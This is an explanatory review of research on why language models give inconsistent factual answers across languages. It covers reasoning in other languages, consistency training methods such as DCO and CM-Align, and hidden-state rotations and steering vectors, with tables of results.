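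Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of one set of questions correctly without thinking, and 26.2% when Gekhman's team replaced its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Related facts also helped. Giving the model a short list of facts from its earlier thinking, without letting it think again, recovered most of the gain from thinking. The team kept statements that linked the answer to the question off the list, but a related fact could still narrow down the possible answers.

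*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly found that in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The study ruled out the possibility that thinking helped mainly by making answers more varied. Weak recall can therefore make a correct answer unlikely even when a model has stored the fact, and a change of language may weaken recall further.

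Scatter also doesn't rule out separate stores. A model might have learned 1992 well from Hindi text and poorly from a few Hebrew texts, so that it favours the same year in both languages but with less confidence in Hebrew. Or it might have learned nothing from Hebrew text and be guessing in Hebrew. Guessing is more likely if facts in large models are as separate as they are in the models that Gaber and colleagues trained.

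### Reasoning in another language

If a model favours the right answer in every language, asking it several times in the same language should work about as well as switching to a better language. Diskind and colleagues designed their experiments to find better prompts, but their results also allow this comparison. They used ECLeKTic and about 2,000 entities from CLIKE, Ifergan's dataset of more widely known facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

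| Method | Attempts | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 1 | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Reasoning in English | 1 | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 1 | 70.4 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning in the question's language, answers combined | 13 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning in languages the model chooses, answers combined | 13 | 75.0 | 59.3 |

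The model chose a language by reasoning about where the fact came from. On ECLeKTic, this worked slightly better than telling the model to reason in the source language, which scored 51.0%.

Piratla's explanation is compatible with the advantage of a single attempt in a chosen language. A model might favour 1992 in both Hindi and Hebrew but be more confident in Hindi, so reasoning in Hindi would give the right year more often. The 13 attempts are a better test of the explanation because combining them should remove much of the random variation without changing the language.

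Combining repeated attempts in the question's language didn't help on CLIKE. A majority vote over 13 attempts was slightly less accurate than a single attempt, and another way of combining them reached only 64.0%. One attempt in a chosen language was more accurate and took far less compute. The difference was largest in languages with non-Latin scripts. In Arabic, the vote got 50.9% right and one attempt in a chosen language got 67.0%, compared with 69.5% and 74.9% in French. If the right answer had usually been the models' most common answer in Arabic, the vote should have recovered many more correct answers.

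On ECLeKTic, combining 13 attempts raised the score by 6.0 points, compared with 8.5 points when the model chose a language. This seems to fit Piratla's account better, but the attempts weren't combined by a plain majority vote. The prompt said that the right answer might be in the minority and that some languages might have better information, so part of the gain may come from judging the answers. With 13 attempts each, choosing the language still scored almost nine points higher.

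On ECLeKTic, at least one of the 13 attempts was correct for 71.6% of the questions when the model reasoned in the question's language, and for 81.7% when it chose which language to reason in. An answer with a probability of 20% would appear at least once in 13 attempts about 95% of the time, so for many of the extra questions, the right answer must have been quite unlikely when the model reasoned in the question's language. Diskind's team warn that counting any correct attempt rewards luck, but both methods had the same number of attempts.

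*When Languages Disagree* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged answers instead of recalling facts. Repeating the judgments in one language soon stopped producing additional correct ones, but judging in other languages continued to do so.

These results count against the idea that the right answer is usually a model's most likely one and the model only needs more attempts, but they don't refute every version of the variance account. If a change of language shrinks the scores enough, the right answer could still be the most likely one with a probability of only 9%. When there are many alternatives, it would then win a vote among 13 sampled answers less than a third of the time. But a model that gives the right answer so rarely has poor access to the fact, even if that answer is still the most likely one.

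The examples show how reasoning in a different language might help. An Italian question asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. Reasoning in English, the model named the University of Buenos Aires, a likely guess. Reasoning in Spanish, it correctly named the National University of La Plata. A Japanese question asked which company had built the Preconsa district. In English, the model misread the name as "Prikon" and found nothing, but in Spanish it named the company PRECONSA. The second answer may not have required any recall, because the district's name, spelled correctly, is also the company's name.

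These experiments included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in thinking turned off. Newer models usually think before answering, mostly in English, so choosing another language might add less for them.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

To check whether the new prompts improved consistency as well as accuracy, Diskind and colleagues applied the old method's agreement rates to the new method's mix of right and wrong answers.

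Suppose that under the old method, pairs agree 95% of the time when both answers are correct, 5% when one is, and 30% when neither is. With a new method, both answers are correct for 60% of the pairs, one for 20% and neither for 20%. If the method affects only accuracy, the expected agreement is:

0.60 × 95% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 64%

Any agreement above 64% would be an additional gain in consistency. The table shows the actual results. The old method in the table is direct answers, which agreed 49.8% of the time.

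| New method | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the question's language | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 66.4% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning in a fixed set of languages, then combining the answers | 68.1% | 74.1% |

Combining answers may explain part of the extra agreement in the last row, but it doesn't explain why agreement also rose when the model made a single attempt in a language it chose. The model may have chosen the same language for both versions of a question. If it considered the Italian and Japanese questions about Stiglitz in Spanish, it would probably give the same answer to both, right or wrong.

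The test also assumes that the pairs in each group remain comparable. When a method corrects the easier mistakes, the remaining questions with two wrong answers are harder than before, and those answers may agree at a different rate. The extra consistency doesn't show whether the model has separate beliefs or lower confidence, because if it favours the same wrong answer in both languages, less random variation would also make its wrong answers agree more often.

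### Disagreement within and between languages

A more direct test would compare how much a model's answers vary within one language with how much they differ between two. Manev sampled four models repeatedly at two temperatures and measured the distance between their answer distributions in different languages, where 0 means identical. The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. He concludes that inconsistency is "at least partly a selection problem", meaning that models have several answers available and select different ones depending on the language.

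But the distance alone can't show whether the model prefers different answers in two languages or is just less confident in one of them. By the same measure, the Hindi and unbiased Hebrew columns in the first table are between 0.3 and 0.4 apart, depending on the base of the logarithm, even though 1992 is the most likely answer in both.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared runs within a language as well as between languages. They studied which steps models choose when they have tools, such as searching or translating, and ran every task twice in each of up to 41 languages. For four models, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero raised the similarity between two runs in the same language from 0.70 to 0.84, but the similarity between languages stayed at about 0.60. If language only added random variation around the same preferred steps, the similarity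 between languages should have risen too.

This result may not apply to facts. Translating a task before starting is useful in Hindi but unnecessary in English, so some of the steps should differ. Even unrelated tasks had a similarity above 0.5, so the similarity between languages could not fall much lower. A similar experiment on ECLeKTic could compare two sets of Hindi answers with each other and with a set of Hebrew answers, at several temperatures. It should use enough attempts to identify the most common answer in each language, which may differ from the answer at temperature zero.

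## Training and steering models to agree across languages

Attempts to make a model's answers consistent across languages also provide evidence about why they were inconsistent. If a developer briefly trains a model on some facts and it then answers questions about other facts more accurately in Hebrew, the training can't have taught it those other facts. Either the model already stored them and now recalls them more easily, or it has become better at guessing or at taking the test.

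### Combining two languages' answers

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduce direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which trains a model to rank the possible answers to a question in the same order in every language. It needs translated questions and answers, but nobody has to mark which answers are correct. For English and Hindi, the training aims at these probabilities:

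new English probability ∝ (old English probability) × (old Hindi probability)^a

new Hindi probability ∝ (old Hindi probability) × (old English probability)^b

The developer chooses a and b so that a × b = 1. If both are 1, the two languages end up with the same probabilities, and the language in which the model is more confident has more influence on them.

Suppose a model considers only two founding years for Kreeda Bharti, 1992 (correct) and 1995. The table gives invented probabilities of 1992.

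| Case | Hindi, before | English, before | Hindi, after | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi more confident, a = b = 1 | 90% | 40% | 86% | 86% |
| English more confident, a = b = 1 | 60% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Hindi more confident, a = 0.1, b = 10 | 90% | 40% | 14% | 45% |

In the first case, the correct year spreads from Hindi to English. In the second, the model at first favours the right year in Hindi and the wrong one in English, but afterwards its answers agree perfectly on the wrong year. The third case pulls Hindi strongly towards English, which developers may want because models are usually most accurate in English. Here it removes a correct answer that had high confidence in Hindi, even though the model's confidence in its English answer was low.

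Liu and colleagues argue that combining a model's probabilities across languages usually helps because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On a multiple-choice exam, the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of Qwen2.5 14B's answers was 0.41 when they were right and 0.98 when they were wrong. Combining its probabilities exactly as the theory prescribes would raise its accuracy from 72.5% in English alone to 77.0%. This gain could come from pooling different facts, if the languages store them separately, or from reducing random variation, if they share them.

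Actual training brought smaller gains. Consistency (RankC) rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points when five models were trained on the exam in 12 languages at once. Aya Expanse 8B became 5.3 points more consistent but only 0.5 points more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 7.5 points of accuracy both in English and in the other languages, so most of its improvement probably had little to do with transferring knowledge between languages.

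The choice of a and b mattered a lot when the team paired English with Swahili, in which most of the models do little better than guessing on this exam.

| Language that the training favours | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| English | 56.6 | about 0 | +4.2 |
| Neither | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

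The most consistent version also lost the most accuracy. Favouring English worked best here, but it changed 54% of the model's Swahili answers for a net gain of only 4.2 points.

### From microeconomics to anatomy

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics and tested it on other subjects. Its consistency rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics. Its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 12.4 points in college mathematics.

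Microeconomics questions don't teach anatomy, so training on them may have improved anatomy scores by helping the model use knowledge it already had. It may instead have corrected a bias in how the model chooses answers. All these questions have four options labelled A to D, so if a model chooses "A" too often in Arabic, training it to match its English choices could correct that bias in every subject. The largest gain was in college mathematics, where recalling facts probably matters less than in anatomy.

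*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* gives some support to this explanation. It compares several methods on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. DCO raised every model's consistency on each task used for training, but training on fill-in-the-blank facts hardly changed the models' results on the lettered exam. Training on common-sense questions, which also have lettered options, raised consistency on the exam by 4.0 to 7.2 points. This gain may therefore come partly from learning a way of choosing letters.

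Other training methods were less reliable. Training the model to prefer its English answers in every language raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank facts by 18 points but lowered it by 13 on the common-sense questions. Another method trains the model on the majority answer across languages, but that answer was correct in only 39% to 60% of cases. Three of the five researchers who made the comparison also helped develop DCO, though a separate group reached a similar conclusion about DCO's consistency.

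### Free answers and unseen languages

That group, von Rad and colleagues, used PolyFact to compare five kinds of training on OLMo 2 7B, which learned mainly from English, and Qwen2.5 7B, which learned from many languages. PolyFact has 58,807 multiple-choice questions, and the 2,039 test facts are separate from the training facts. Apart from DCO, the methods were:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct answer in each language separately.
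- CM-Align, which trains the model to prefer answers that match its behaviour in English.
- Reinforcement learning with pooled rewards, in which the model attempts each question in all 12 languages and learns from comparing the scores.
- Continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict more text, here mostly TED talks with their translations.

During reinforcement learning, each correct answer earns one point, a reply that isn't among the options loses half a point, and getting all 12 languages right earns a bonus point. An attempt with 11 correct answers and one wrong option therefore scores 11, while a perfect attempt scores 13. If every attempt at a fact gets the same score, the model learns nothing from it, so training concentrates on facts where the scores vary.

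The team also used KLAR, which requires a model to write its own answer. The table gives each model's starting percentages, followed by the changes in percentage points. The multiple-choice column covers the nine languages with the most training text.

| Model and training | Multiple choice | Right in all 12 languages | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Free answers, 7 trained languages | Free answers, 10 unseen languages |
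|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, before | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +2.6 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +0.1 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Continued pretraining | −0.2 | +1.1 | 0.0 | −7.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
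| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| Continued pretraining | −5.2 | −1.4 | +0.3 | −8.8 | −12.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy most, and DCO raised consistency most. But DCO also spread mistakes across languages. Of the additional questions that each model answered identically in all 12 languages after DCO, OLMo got more than a third wrong (2.6 of 7.3 points) and Qwen got a sixth wrong.

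CM-Align improved OLMo's free answers the most, while reinforcement learning worked best for Qwen's. Much of the improvement extended to languages not included in the training. After reinforcement learning, OLMo gained 12.6 points in Catalan and 11.5 in Dutch but became slightly less accurate in Greek and Hebrew. The team removed test items that overlapped with PolyFact, so the training probably didn't supply these answers.

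Von Rad's team conclude that inconsistency has more to do with unreliable access to knowledge than with missing knowledge. Their results support this, but they don't show that the problem was access from one particular language. OLMo's score on free answers also rose in English, from 62.9% to about 74%, compared with 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese and 8.1% to 16.8% in Japanese, so English's lead over both grew in percentage points. The test compares short answers with the expected text, so a model could also score higher by learning to reply with only a name.

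Continued pretraining made free-form answers worse in both models. The team think it disrupted how the models respond without removing facts. This explanation fits OLMo better than Qwen, because OLMo's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed while Qwen's fell.

### When the right answers differ

Consistency isn't always desirable. *A Systematic Evaluation* gives the example of whether to tip after a meal in a restaurant, where the usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese. If a model says yes with a probability of 95% in English and 20% in Japanese, DCO with equal strengths would move both to 83%. (An answer that named the country could be the same in both languages and still be right, but a model that has to pick yes or no can't give one.)

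The researchers looked for this kind of damage after training models on questions that have the same answer everywhere, and found little. On 100 questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese, DCO changed Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by at most half a point in either language. On open questions about everyday life, most changes were small, but in one case Gemma 3 4B lost 4.3 points in languages other than English.

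This is only partly reassuring, because the training didn't include any local questions. A simple probe could tell local questions from universal ones, which may be why training on universal questions barely affected the answers to local ones. A developer who applied DCO directly to questions about tipping or the inventor of the radio would be training the model toward the very agreement that causes the harm.

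### Rotating the hidden states

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and adjust the hidden states as the model runs. Ahmad and colleagues, whose toy example showed how a model could miss the difference between true and false claims in Arabic, correct the mismatch with a shift and a rotation:

new hidden state = (hidden state − Arabic average) × R + English average

R is a rotation that the team calculate from 750 claims in both languages. In the toy example, the Arabic average is (5, 5, 0). Subtracting it from the true claim at (4, 7, 0) gives (−1, 2, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (2, 1, 0). The same steps move the false claim from (4, 3, 0) to (−2, 1, 0). The model uses the first number, which was 4 for both claims and is now 2 for the true claim and −2 for the false one.

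On 750 other claims, Llama 3.2 3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, close to its English score of 0.857. Across eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the correction closed an average of 75% of the gap with English. The same rotation applies to every claim in a language, so it can't contain the answers, just as the translation and recall vectors of Lu's team can't. It also preserves the distances between hidden states. The models must therefore have already represented much of the difference between true and false claims, at least for claims they only had to judge.

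By comparing the models' answers with a probe, Ahmad's team attributed 0.026 of the average gap to weaker information in the hidden states and 0.021 to poorer use of that information. The correction closed more than 0.021 of the gap because afterwards the models used the available information at least as well in other languages as in English.

Less constrained adjustments can do harm. When the team fitted a map that could stretch and flatten the hidden states as well as rotate them, the models did worse than with no correction. INCLINE, an earlier method that uses such maps, produced the most extreme result in *A Systematic Evaluation*. After the researchers fitted it to Aya Expanse with fill-in-the-blank facts, the model chose the same letter almost every time on the multiple-choice exam. Its consistency rose by 26.5 points, and its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing.

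Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) instead bring the languages into a shared space with autoencoders, networks that compress hidden states and then rebuild them. Ahmad and colleagues say this method improves consistency while largely preserving accuracy, but they report that their own rotation produced gains five to thirteen times as large on the two tests from Ghorbanpour's study.

### Steering English answers towards other languages

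Manev worked in the opposite direction, trying to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He had first measured how far apart the answers of four models, including Gemma, were in different languages. For the experiment, he used subjects on which Gemma's answers differed.

The simplest method was a prompt telling the model to adopt the perspective of someone from the relevant group. In one version of the test, this reduced the distance from the model's Bulgarian answers (0.583 to 0.490) and its German answers (0.524 to 0.396). Steering vectors, which Manev built from pairs of answers favoured in English and in the other language, reduced the distances to 0.504 for Bulgarian and 0.436 for German.

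The steering vectors had much worse side effects than the prompt. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 subjects and improved them for 36, while the prompt changed very little. The prompt also worked on 50 everyday scenarios per language, written in English, in which the model chose between a local option and one more typical of English-speaking countries. The model chose the local option 86% of the time with the prompt, compared with 33% both with a steering vector and with neither method.

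The prompt doesn't supply the answers, so Gemma can evidently reach some of the answers it prefers in Bulgarian from an English question. This is hard to reconcile with completely separate stores of facts for each language. But most of the distance between the English and Bulgarian answers remained, and Manev measured how closely the answers matched those in the other language, not whether they were correct. If the prompt led Gemma to repeat in English a mistake it otherwise makes only in Bulgarian, that would count as a success.
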